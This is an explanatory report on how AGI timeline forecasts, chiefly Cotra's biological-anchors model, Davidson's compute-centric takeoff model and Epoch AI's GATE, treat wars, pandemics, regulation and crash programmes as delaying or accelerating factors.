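# How AGI timeline reports count delaying and accelerating factors

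## What do AGI timeline reports forecast, and what counts as a delaying or accelerating factor?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. The level most people have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. A forecast is sometimes a single year, but more often it is a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later year, which forecasters call the median. Such forecasts go back decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress.

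Most forecasters get their dates by extending trends in computing power, spending and software. A war that cut off the supply of chips or a government ban on large training runs could delay AGI, and a large publicly funded programme could accelerate it. Some forecasters give such events a probability, some state that they assume none will happen, and many never mention them. Two reports can therefore give the same median date when only one of them accounts for these events.

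### What the date is a date of

AGI has no agreed definition, and a change of wording can move the forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. The two goals sound almost identical, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap.

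Other forecasters estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever form the AI takes. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the landmark forecast of its time, gave a more exact definition in the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*. She counts AI as transformative if it could speed up economic growth tenfold, because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1% a year after it.

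The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts when a series of narrower milestones will be reached. The first is an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. The second is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. The third is an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the fourth is superintelligence, which is much better than the best human experts.

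Which disruptions matter depends on the milestone. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a depression that kept firms from buying AI would not affect their milestone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much stricter one, which requires AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and companies to have deployed it at scale by 2043. A war that wrecked chip factories just after the scientific breakthrough would prevent the stricter milestone from being met by 2043 but barely affect the one based on feasibility.

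### Who publishes forecasts, and the main kinds

Academics, research groups, grantmakers, forecasting websites and private individuals all publish timelines. Their methods fall into a few families.

- Forecasters who use biological anchors, as Cotra did, estimate how much computation it would take to train something as capable as a human brain, and then when somebody could afford it.
- Compute-centric modellers also start from computing power, but add equations for how much AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.
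- Authors of a probability cascade split the arrival of AGI into steps that must all succeed and multiply the probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do with ten steps.
- Expert surveys collect the guesses of people who build AI.
- Forecasting tournaments, websites such as Metaculus and teams such as Samotsvety pool the judgement of people who, in many cases, have a good record on other questions.
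- Scenario writers narrate one future in detail, as in AI 2027, a 2025 story of rapid progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later checked against events.

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI sorted ten forecasts into those based on an explicit model and those based on judgement. The median was 2052 in Cotra's model and beyond 2100 in a model that relied mostly on base rates. The judgement-based forecasts were generally earlier, such as 2043 for Samotsvety and 2039 for Metaculus. Epoch AI regarded these as closer to people's complete views. It explained the earlier dates by saying that the forecasters were probably reacting to recent progress in machine learning. Allowing for wars and depressions, which the models leave out, would have made the forecasts later, so any allowance the forecasters made for disruption must have been small compared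 with the effect of that progress.

By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). METR, which measures AI capabilities, estimates that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew heavily on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

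Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls a median in the 2050s no longer plausible, so it is not a current prediction. The forecasts from 2020 to 2023 are still useful for how they treat disruption, because a list of possible derailments can be sound even if the forecast date is wrong.

### Three ways a factor can enter a forecast

A trend parameter is a number that sets a steady rate. Cotra's report relies on three trends, which Epoch AI lists as better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. Together they determine effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training, scaled up for improvements in algorithms. (If a new algorithm needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles.)

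Changing a trend parameter can move a forecast date a long way, even without a dramatic event. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for how fast the leading AI company's computing power and workforce would grow, which moved its forecast for a coding milestone about a year later. The researcher Tom Davidson's compute-centric model originally gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer figures it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

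Trend parameters can also include the effects of shocks. A growth rate fitted to the years since 2019 already reflects a pandemic, so a forecaster who then subtracts something for pandemics may be counting the same effect twice. This risk applies only to shocks of a size that the data contain, and no recent trend includes a war between the United States and China.

A feedback loop is acceleration that comes from a forecasting model's own equations. The usual example is AI research, where better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Investment can work the same way if AI products earn money that pays for more chips.

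In the delaying example, that loop slows because ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project found that they had left this out of their earlier model, in which AI that doubled the pace of software research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. They fixed the mistake and also lowered their estimate of how much early AI systems help. Together, the two changes delayed the predicted coding milestone by about two years.

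Discrete events can also change the pace of AI development, in either direction. Economists would call many of them exogenous shocks because they originate outside the forecasting model. A derailment is a discrete event that stops AI from reaching the stated level by the stated date. An accelerant is a discrete event or decision that makes AI reach that level sooner.

One example of a derailment is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay by someone who disclaims expertise on China, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic estimate, in which world production of microprocessors stays at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

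One accelerating factor is mobilization, in which a government redirects money, people and industry to an urgent goal, as in wartime. In AI 2027, the Chinese state merges the country's AI projects and heavily prioritizes getting chips. The AI Futures Project concluded in August 2026 that this had probably not happened yet.

Loops and events can overlap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat war as a discrete derailment, but they also think war becomes much more likely as AGI gets close, because rival states would fear for their economies and armies. AI progress would partly cause such a war, and people would call it exogenous mostly because nobody has modelled the connection.

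### What it means when a factor is missing

Suppose that a report contains no mention of war. What you can conclude depends on what sort of number the report offers.

A model's output follows from its equations and parameters. Leaving war out of the equations doesn't show whether the modeller expects a war. People have misunderstood each other about this. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends Cotra's report against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of its main complaints is that Yudkowsky attacked assumptions the report does not make, including assumptions about how the report's compute estimates relate to anyone's complete view of timelines.

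A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. Grace and colleagues asked about the 2047 milestone on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." This assumption deliberately excludes war, so a war would not show that the respondents were wrong.

To get from a conditional forecast to an ordinary one, you need two more numbers: the chance of the disruption, and the chance of AGI if it happens. The formula is

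P(AGI by a date) = P(AGI by then, given no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(AGI by then, given disruption) × P(disruption).

In an invented example, the chance of AGI by some date is 50% without a disruption, and the chance of a disruption is 20%. If a disruption lowers the chance of AGI to 30%, the overall figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 46%. If it sets off a crash programme and raises the chance to 60%, the overall figure is 52%. The correction is modest either way, but its sign depends on whether a disruption would delay or accelerate AGI, which a forecaster who only estimates the chance of a war never has to consider.

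An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's final view after adjusting a model's output for what the model omits. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the group's model. He thought this overconfident and lowered it to 60%. If such a forecast omits war, the forecaster either judged it too unlikely or too minor to matter, or forgot about it. The Taiwan essay makes this complaint about the group's earlier all-things-considered forecasts, which did not mention a conflict. The essay accepts that modellers may leave such shocks out if they flag the omission and estimate the shocks' probability where it is significant.

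In practice, these labels are not always reliable. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they had not been clear about which kind of forecast they were making. Their supporting documents implied that they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. They decided to make their later forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

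Even an explicit condition can be hard to interpret. In November the group's stated condition was that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. That clearly excludes a negotiated pause, but on a literal reading it doesn't exclude a blockade of Taiwan, which would slow AI down without anyone having chosen to do so. The forecast would therefore still have to account for the possibility of a blockade.

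### Five questions for every report

Because factors enter by different routes and go missing for different reasons, it helps to put the same questions to each report.

1. Does the forecaster name the factor? An allowance for "unknown unknowns" may cover a pandemic, but nobody can check it or argue with it.
2. Does the factor have a probability?
3. Does it have a size, in months or years gained or lost? A probability of war says little about dates without one.
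4. Can it move the date in both directions, or has the forecaster filed it in advance as a delay?
5. Does the published date change because of it? Some reports discuss a risk at length and then leave the number alone.

A forecaster can account for delaying factors well in some ways and badly in others. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a forecaster reworks Cotra's model and adjusts their personal estimate for pandemics, wars and disruptions of the world economy. The forecaster names these factors and lets them change the published distribution, but doesn't give each one a separate probability or size, and says they all "lengthen timelines."

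The Taiwan essay is close to the reverse. It gives betting-market odds of an invasion (around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030) and a range of estimates for lost chip production, but no AGI date that an invasion could shift. It also covers effects in both directions. Leaders who realise AGI's importance in the middle of a war might start secret crash programmes, or the two sides might sabotage each other so thoroughly that AGI comes much later.

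## What does the biological-anchors report say about wars, pandemics and other shocks?

Ajeya Cotra deliberately left shocks out of her 2020 forecast, writing in the report that she had not attempted to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research." The model has no input for the chance of a war, a pandemic or a depression, so its median near 2050 assumes that none of them interferes. The report does discuss regulation and huge state projects, and both have some effect on the numbers.

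### How Cotra got from the brain to a date

Cotra, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when an AI developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would count as transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. Filan (2021) interviewed her about the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

Cotra began with the computing power of the human brain. Each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 arithmetic operations. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain. Things people design tend to be less efficient than things that evolved, so she guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need about ten times the brain's computing power.

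Estimating how much computation it would take to train such a model is much harder. Cotra made six estimates, the "biological anchors", and weighted them by how plausible she found them. Three of the estimates differ only in the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. A language model gets feedback after every word, whereas a student may spend an hour on a maths problem before checking the answer. Longer horizons require more computation for training. Epoch AI's guide to the report lists the weights.

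| Anchor | What it measures | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while a child grows up | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | from about 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | in between | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | up to about 10³⁸ | 20% |
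| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all our ancestors' nervous systems computed | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | unknown | 10% |

The last row is an allowance for technical failure. Cotra had it shrink to 3% by 2100.

She then projected three trends. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she had that figure double every two and a half years before eventually levelling off. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. (When she read numbers off her spreadsheet for Filan, the doubling time for spending was two and a half years.)

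For any year, the probability is a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(affordable by year *y*) = Σ weight of anchor × P(operations needed in year *y* ≤ dollars spent × operations per dollar).

In 2050, for example, one per cent of American GDP would be roughly $500 billion, and a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so the largest affordable run would have about 2 × 10³² operations. If algorithms had become a thousand times as efficient, that run would be equivalent to one of 2 × 10³⁵ operations with 2020 methods. That is near the middle of the range covered by the three horizon anchors, which get most of the weight, so the model's probability for 2050 is close to a half.

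The full calculation gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an early review of the report. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her estimates for 2036, which range from 2% with her most conservative inputs to 45% with her most aggressive ones. Her best guesses give 18%.

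### Regulation and state projects

Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because obstacles she could not foresee might get in the way, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI. Epoch AI gives regulation as an example of an unforeseen obstacle. Cotra's own probability for 2036 was 15%, compared with the model's 18%, so regulation and all other unforeseen obstacles together seem to have lowered her estimate by about three percentage points. She did not say how much of that was for regulation.

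This allowance is small for a model that treats computing power as the bottleneck. Advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars each, which a government can easily find and control. If computing power limits AI, it is also the obvious thing to restrict, and a twenty-year international limit would matter more than most of the inputs Cotra estimated.

The model accounts for state projects more clearly. Cotra based the 1% ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also describes the spending term as covering large actors such as governments. The curve therefore already includes spending on the scale of a national effort, so a forecaster who added a crash programme would have to avoid counting the same money twice.

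The spending curve has no sudden jump at the start. In the version Cotra discussed with Filan, spending grows at a steady rate and does not reach the ceiling until 2050. A government that believed it was in a race could reach it in a few years.

### What a shock would have to change

Cotra gave Filan figures for how a mobilization would change the forecast. If developers were immediately willing to spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion, the chance of transformative AI within five years would rise from 3% to 10%. If spending doubled every year, it would reach the model's ceiling around 2035, and the chance by 2036 would rise from 20% to 25%. Raising the ceiling to 10% of GDP, a wartime level of effort, would change almost nothing for the next 15 years, because spending would not have reached even the old ceiling by then. In this model, a crash programme brings the date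 forward mainly by raising spending quickly.

Physical limits leave room for a fast start. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers an American project that takes over private computing resources and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The paper estimates that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, even allowing for shortages of electric power. On Cotra's original inputs, nobody could afford a run of that size until about 2035.

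In Cotra's model, a war over Taiwan would have to be represented as a change in the price of hardware. If the war stopped computation from getting cheaper for five years and the old trend then resumed, a dollar would buy a quarter as much computation as Cotra projected. But spending would keep growing and algorithms would keep improving at their usual rates, so the forecast would slip by only about a year and a half.

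That is probably far too mild. The model includes a price for computation but no limit on the number of chips, so anyone in the model with enough money can buy more. If the chip factories were gone, extra money would not buy more chips for years. A forecaster could imitate this with an enormous jump in price, but that jump would be a guess about what the model was supposed to work out.

A depression's effect on GDP would barely change the forecast. Cotra assumed that GDP would grow by 3% every year from 2025 to 2100. If a slump permanently made the economy a tenth smaller, the spending ceiling would also be a tenth lower. This would delay the forecast by about two months if spending had already reached the ceiling, and not at all if it had not. The greater danger is that a depression could make investors more cautious, which would slow the growth of spending. Cotra told Filan that if spending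 took three years to double instead of two and a half, it would not reach the ceiling until 2070.

A pandemic has no obvious place in the model. It might slow researchers down, and so slow improvements in algorithms, or it might push people and money towards computing. The modeller would have to decide which effect to assume before changing any inputs.

### Karnofsky's defence

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the critics' complaints about the model but argued that they expected the wrong thing from it. He thought it almost certain that nobody would build transformative AI in the way the model assumes. He also thought the model ignores factors that anyone could already identify and that would almost certainly be significant.

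He contrasted it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. But a commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her report, called it the counterpart of a climate model. The commenter wanted everyone to base their timelines on some version of it, adjusted for whatever it left out.

Karnofsky found the model useful for ruling out extreme views. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with anyone whose estimate for 2060 was between 25% and 75%, because by then the world would be "swimming in compute", but not with anyone whose estimate was outside that range.

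Bounds like these can hold even when the model leaves out quite large risks. A 20% chance of a war that ruled out transformative AI before 2036 would lower the model's 18% probability to a little over 14%, still above Karnofsky's minimum. The defence is weaker for his later dates, because a claim about 2100 has to allow for eighty years of possible wars and bans. The obstacles he discusses are of a different kind, such as a shortage of training data or tasks that AI cannot learn by trial and error. He lowered his probability for 2060 from 60–65% to 50%, but only because he thought such a striking claim carried a burden of proof.

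His bounds have held up worst at the early end. He found it hard to agree with anyone who thought transformative AI by 2036 was more likely than not, which is now a common view. He did see why the model's forecast might be too late, since Cotra had left out the feedback loop between AI profits and investment.

### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal estimates of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance.

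First, she lowered the bar for what AI would have to do. She had previously imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning work, since this would speed up AI progress many times over and lead to the other abilities. Such systems might also not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to about the size of the brain. These changes all reduced her estimate of the computation required.

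Cotra also raised the starting point of her hardware trend, because hardware in 2020 had provided nearly ten times as much computation per dollar as she had assumed. She left the rate of improvement unchanged. She had extrapolated spending and research progress as plain trends, but now expected profits to draw in more investment and AI to take over some of the research. Tom Davidson built these feedback loops into the compute-centric model that followed. Her other reasons were evidence that the approach was working. Deep learning had not stalled, and AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

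She also gave two reasons for a later date, which she considered much weaker than the reasons for an earlier one. The Chinchilla results, new research on how to train language models efficiently, implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. Companies had also been slower than she expected to turn language models into valuable products.

These reasons all concern the computation required, a trend, a feedback loop or the evidence for the method. None is a discrete event in the outside world, although major ones had occurred. Cotra did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic began while she was drafting it, and Russia invaded Ukraine about six months before the update. Her impression, which she had not checked closely, was that the price of computation had kept falling at about the rate she had projected.

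### What made the forecast wrong

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective can help assess whether leaving out shocks made the forecast less accurate. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because researchers could not optimise for it directly, so she lengthened the halving time. The actual halving time was under eight months. Later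 research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, so the rush of money into AI after 2022 was not the main thing she missed. The retrospective mentions one sudden change she did not foresee, the arrival around 2024 of models that use extra computation to reason before they answer. According to the retrospective, that change was too small to explain the error.

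No war, pandemic or government decision is among the causes of the forecast's error. The forecast also underestimated growth in effective compute, whereas people usually worry about overestimates. From 2020 to 2025, effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as forecast, despite a pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If Cotra had subtracted something for disruptions, her forecast would have been further off.

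The trend mattered so much more than the shocks partly because an error in a growth rate compounds. Over five years, the mistake about algorithms grows to a factor of about 65, whereas the five-year freeze in hardware prices imagined above makes a difference of a factor of four. Shocks of the size that actually occurred were always likely to have a much smaller effect than an error like that. The same would not be true of a war that destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories.

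The Astral Codex Ten retrospective treats leaving out disasters as normal, because any forecast has to assume some background conditions. It compares the assumption that computing power will keep getting cheaper to the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth. Leaving out meteors is reasonable because they are too unlikely to affect the forecast, but leaving out a war over Taiwan is less reasonable because such a war is far more likely.

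Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised the model on related grounds. Cotra used a distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude for the computation required, but single values for the halving times of hardware prices and algorithms. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident. With a distribution for each halving time, the model would have given more weight to very early dates. It could also have represented a war as a small chance that the price of computation stops falling for a decade.

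## How do compute-centric models represent acceleration, and where could a shock enter?

Cotra projected spending, hardware and algorithms as trends that AI itself does not affect. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps her estimates of the computation required but lets early AI speed up the work that leads to later AI. Epoch AI's economic model GATE (2025) does this too, and calculates how much an economy would choose to invest in AI. In both models, acceleration follows from the equations, but a user has to change the inputs by hand to add a war or a ban.

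### From a compute requirement to a date

In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. For AI to count as able to automate a task, it must be able to perform the task "readily", meaning that firms could profitably put it to work within a year of making this a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. The milestone can be met before AI replaces any workers, so the forecast is about capability rather than adoption.

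His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. This is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI, because he thinks AGI is harder. Training AI that could perform 20% of tasks would take 10³² operations. The gap between them is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

The evidence for the size of this gap is thin, and Davidson thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. The link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, suggests about five, because he guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size.

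The time it takes to cross the gap is then a simple division:

years = size of the gap ÷ yearly growth in effective compute,

where the growth in effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run. With human investment alone, Davidson gets about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, four orders take eight years. Adding bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years, and letting AI help with the research shortens it to about five.

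He also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median time to cross the gap was about three years, and the median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the date he gives for Cotra's model.

### The research feedback loop

A larger training run produces AI that can do more of the tasks involved in research. Algorithms and chips then improve faster, which gives the next training run more effective compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run AI, so more copies can work on each task.

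The full *Takeoff speeds report* has a simple version of the mathematics for software:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f.

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. The growth rate of research input is (1 − f) times the growth rate of L, plus f times the growth rate of C. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 25 percentage points of growth once it has taken over a quarter of the tasks, which is as much as Davidson expects from hiring people at full speed. He thinks AI would actually match hiring somewhat later, because the tasks that AI can't do would hold back the rest.

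Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on the returns to research, which Davidson calls r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one. But if r is greater than 1, the same chips can by then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so the doubling takes less time. Software then improves faster and faster even if nobody builds another chip. If r is less than 1, progress slows unless the supply of chips grows.

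Davidson's guess for software is 1.25, not far above the threshold. He got 2.5 from data on image recognition and halved it, making the same allowance for slower progress as Cotra did. His figure for hardware is about 5, but factories have to make the new chips before anyone can use them, which slows that loop.

In his central scenario, AI's help cuts the time needed to cross the gap from 14 years to five. It also accounts for about six years of the difference between his date for AGI and Cotra's, while faster growth in spending accounts for only about two.

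### What sets off the investment ramp-up

Davidson expects investment to grow much faster once the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries "wake up" to what AI could be worth. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He values 1% of tasks at about $500 billion a year in wages, so the trigger corresponds to about $3 trillion a year.

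| Input | Growth after the trigger | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in the world | Doubles about every 3 years | Wartime munitions, TSMC's growth, the time it takes to build a chip factory |
| Share of the world's chips used in the largest training run | Doubles or triples every year, up to about 10% | Growth from 2012 to 2018, adjusted down for engineering problems |
| Hardware research | Doubles about every 4 years, instead of about every 17 | American research after the Second World War, research spending by chip companies |
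| Software research | Doubles a little faster than every 3 years, instead of every 3½ | Recent growth in the number of AI researchers |

(The range in the second row is there because Davidson's summary calls the increase a tripling but gives a growth rate of 72% a year, which is closer to a doubling on the continuous rates he uses.)

In this model, Davidson used war as evidence of how fast an economy can speed up. Munitions output in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly doubled every one and a half to three and a half years. He chose a rate towards the slow end for chips because their supply chain is more complicated and nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make them. He also used evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of papers about the disease grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, which made him think scientists are more willing and able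 to switch fields than he had assumed.

The ramp-up therefore resembles a mobilization, except that AI's own progress triggers it. A government that began a crash programme for another reason, such as fear of a rival, would start the same process early. Davidson notes that very large training runs could also start it early and so bring AGI forward by many years.

He worried that his ramp-up was too conservative, because it changes how fast spending on hardware research grows, with no sudden jump at the start. Progress in hardware depends on all the research done so far, so a faster growth rate takes a long time to have its full effect. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, the accumulated total would take about eight years to reach 10% growth. A crash programme that doubled the budget overnight would skip part of that delay.

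The trigger may also come too late. The rush of money into AI began after 2022, yet even in December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' revenue at only about $20 billion a year. That is far below $3 trillion, though revenue is a poor measure of what AI could readily do.

A more basic problem is that people in the model can react to powerful AI only by spending more on it. In reality, an AI that could do 6% of the world's cognitive work might also alarm people. A government might respond by restricting training runs, or a rival state might attack the factories.

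### Investment in Epoch AI's model

Davidson did not model why anyone invests, and called his assumptions about it "hacky". *GATE* replaces the trigger with the choices of an imaginary planner who runs the whole economy. The planner tries to maximise people's total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips and data centres, AI research, and ordinary capital such as machinery.

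In the model, investment produces effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and the planner can reinvest some of the extra output in AI. The model has no 6% threshold and no fixed growth rate afterwards, so the size of the ramp-up depends on the user's settings. In the basic version, the planner knows the future exactly, so it can start investing before AI has proved its value.

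Several frictions limit how fast this can happen. Adjustment costs make it expensive to expand the stock of chips or other capital quickly. Energy supply limits computation, and so would the heat computers release into the environment if people built enough of them. Users can also add a resource that investment cannot increase, such as land.

*GATE* has two optional add-ons, both of which would tend to slow investment. One makes the planner unsure how much compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks and has it learn from what happens. Epoch AI expects this to make investment more cautious. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits research brings to people who didn't pay for it, so the planner spends too little on research.

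The uncertainty add-on covers only uncertainty about the technology, so it leaves out wars and bans. The planner may be unsure whether a training run will work, but faces no uncertainty about whether the chip factories will still exist next year.

### The dates these models give now

The date from Davidson's model depends on the version and the settings. The AI Futures Project cites 2040, Davidson's summary gives a median of 2043, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. With newer data, the medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* gives 2034 with its median parameters.

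When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, his median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2034. He also wrote that a less conservative assumption about algorithms would bring AGI forward by two to five years. The revisions to his model come from ordinary inputs like these, and the new dates include no separate allowance for a war or a crash programme.

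A shock matters more to the new dates than it did to the old ones. In 2023, Davidson's simulations gave a 10% chance of AGI by about 2030 and an 80% chance by about 2070. A three-year interruption would have been small compared with that range, but it is a large part of the time left before an early-2030s median.

### Built-in brakes and missing interruptions

These models also include factors that slow progress. In Davidson's model, the returns to research shrink towards zero as hardware and software approach their physical limits, and researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Machinery also becomes a bottleneck, and he guesses that an unlimited number of AGIs with no extra equipment would raise GDP only about sixfold.

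He also treats the supply of chips as a limit. In an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he points out that someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips at that time couldn't have. Nvidia, which made most of them, had data-centre revenue of about $10 billion in 2022. This limit is on how quickly supply can grow, and it doesn't cover a sudden fall in supply.

Davidson's summary has a list of the model's main limitations:

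- It has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.
- AI improves smoothly, with no sudden jumps.
- People move to new work at once when AI takes over their tasks.
- Training data is not an input.
- Nobody in the model has an explicit reason to invest.

This list does not include war, pandemics or supply disruptions. Davidson discusses regulation under deployment, and expects it to cause only short delays in AI research and chip production because these activities don't serve the public directly and so face fewer rules. That argument may hold for consumer protection, but it is less convincing for national security rules such as the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

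After running the model, he adjusted its results by judgement, partly to allow for ordinary testing and delays in deployment. He says he did not allow for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding a system back for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe. His final estimates of the speed of the transition are therefore conditional on no such effort.

The limitations listed in the introduction to *GATE* are also technical or economic. For example, the model leaves out training data as an input and productivity growth outside AI, uses a fixed list of tasks, and treats consumer preferences simply. Epoch AI suggests extending the model to study taxes, subsidies and labour-market regulation. A subsidy could represent part of a crash programme, and a tax a mild restriction. Neither the limitations nor the suggested extensions include war or the loss of chip supply.

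Compute-centric models include gradual forces that speed up or slow down AI progress, but they leave readers to account for sudden events of either kind. They also treat people's responses to AI's success unevenly, because success in these models can attract money and talent but cannot provoke a ban or a war.

### Where a user could put a shock

Davidson's model, unlike Cotra's, has a stock of chips that grows with each year's production, so a user can represent a war over Taiwan by setting production to zero.

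The effect of a war that stopped the supply of new chips depends heavily on when it happens. Just after the ramp-up begins, the largest training run grows mostly by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. Using Davidson's central growth rates and ignoring AI's help with research, effective compute then grows by about 0.66 orders of magnitude a year. The war would reduce this to about 0.46, which would come from the growing share and better software. Once the share has reached its ceiling, the same war would cut growth from about 0.4 to 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, because only software would still be improving. At that rate, effective compute would take more than seven years to grow tenfold.

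A crash programme could use up the same slack at once. Davidson describes one large actor buying most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and training a model with 100 times as much computation as any before it. That is three to five years of growth at his usual rates. But the share of chips can only rise to its ceiling once, so some of this gain is growth that Davidson's model would have projected for later anyway.

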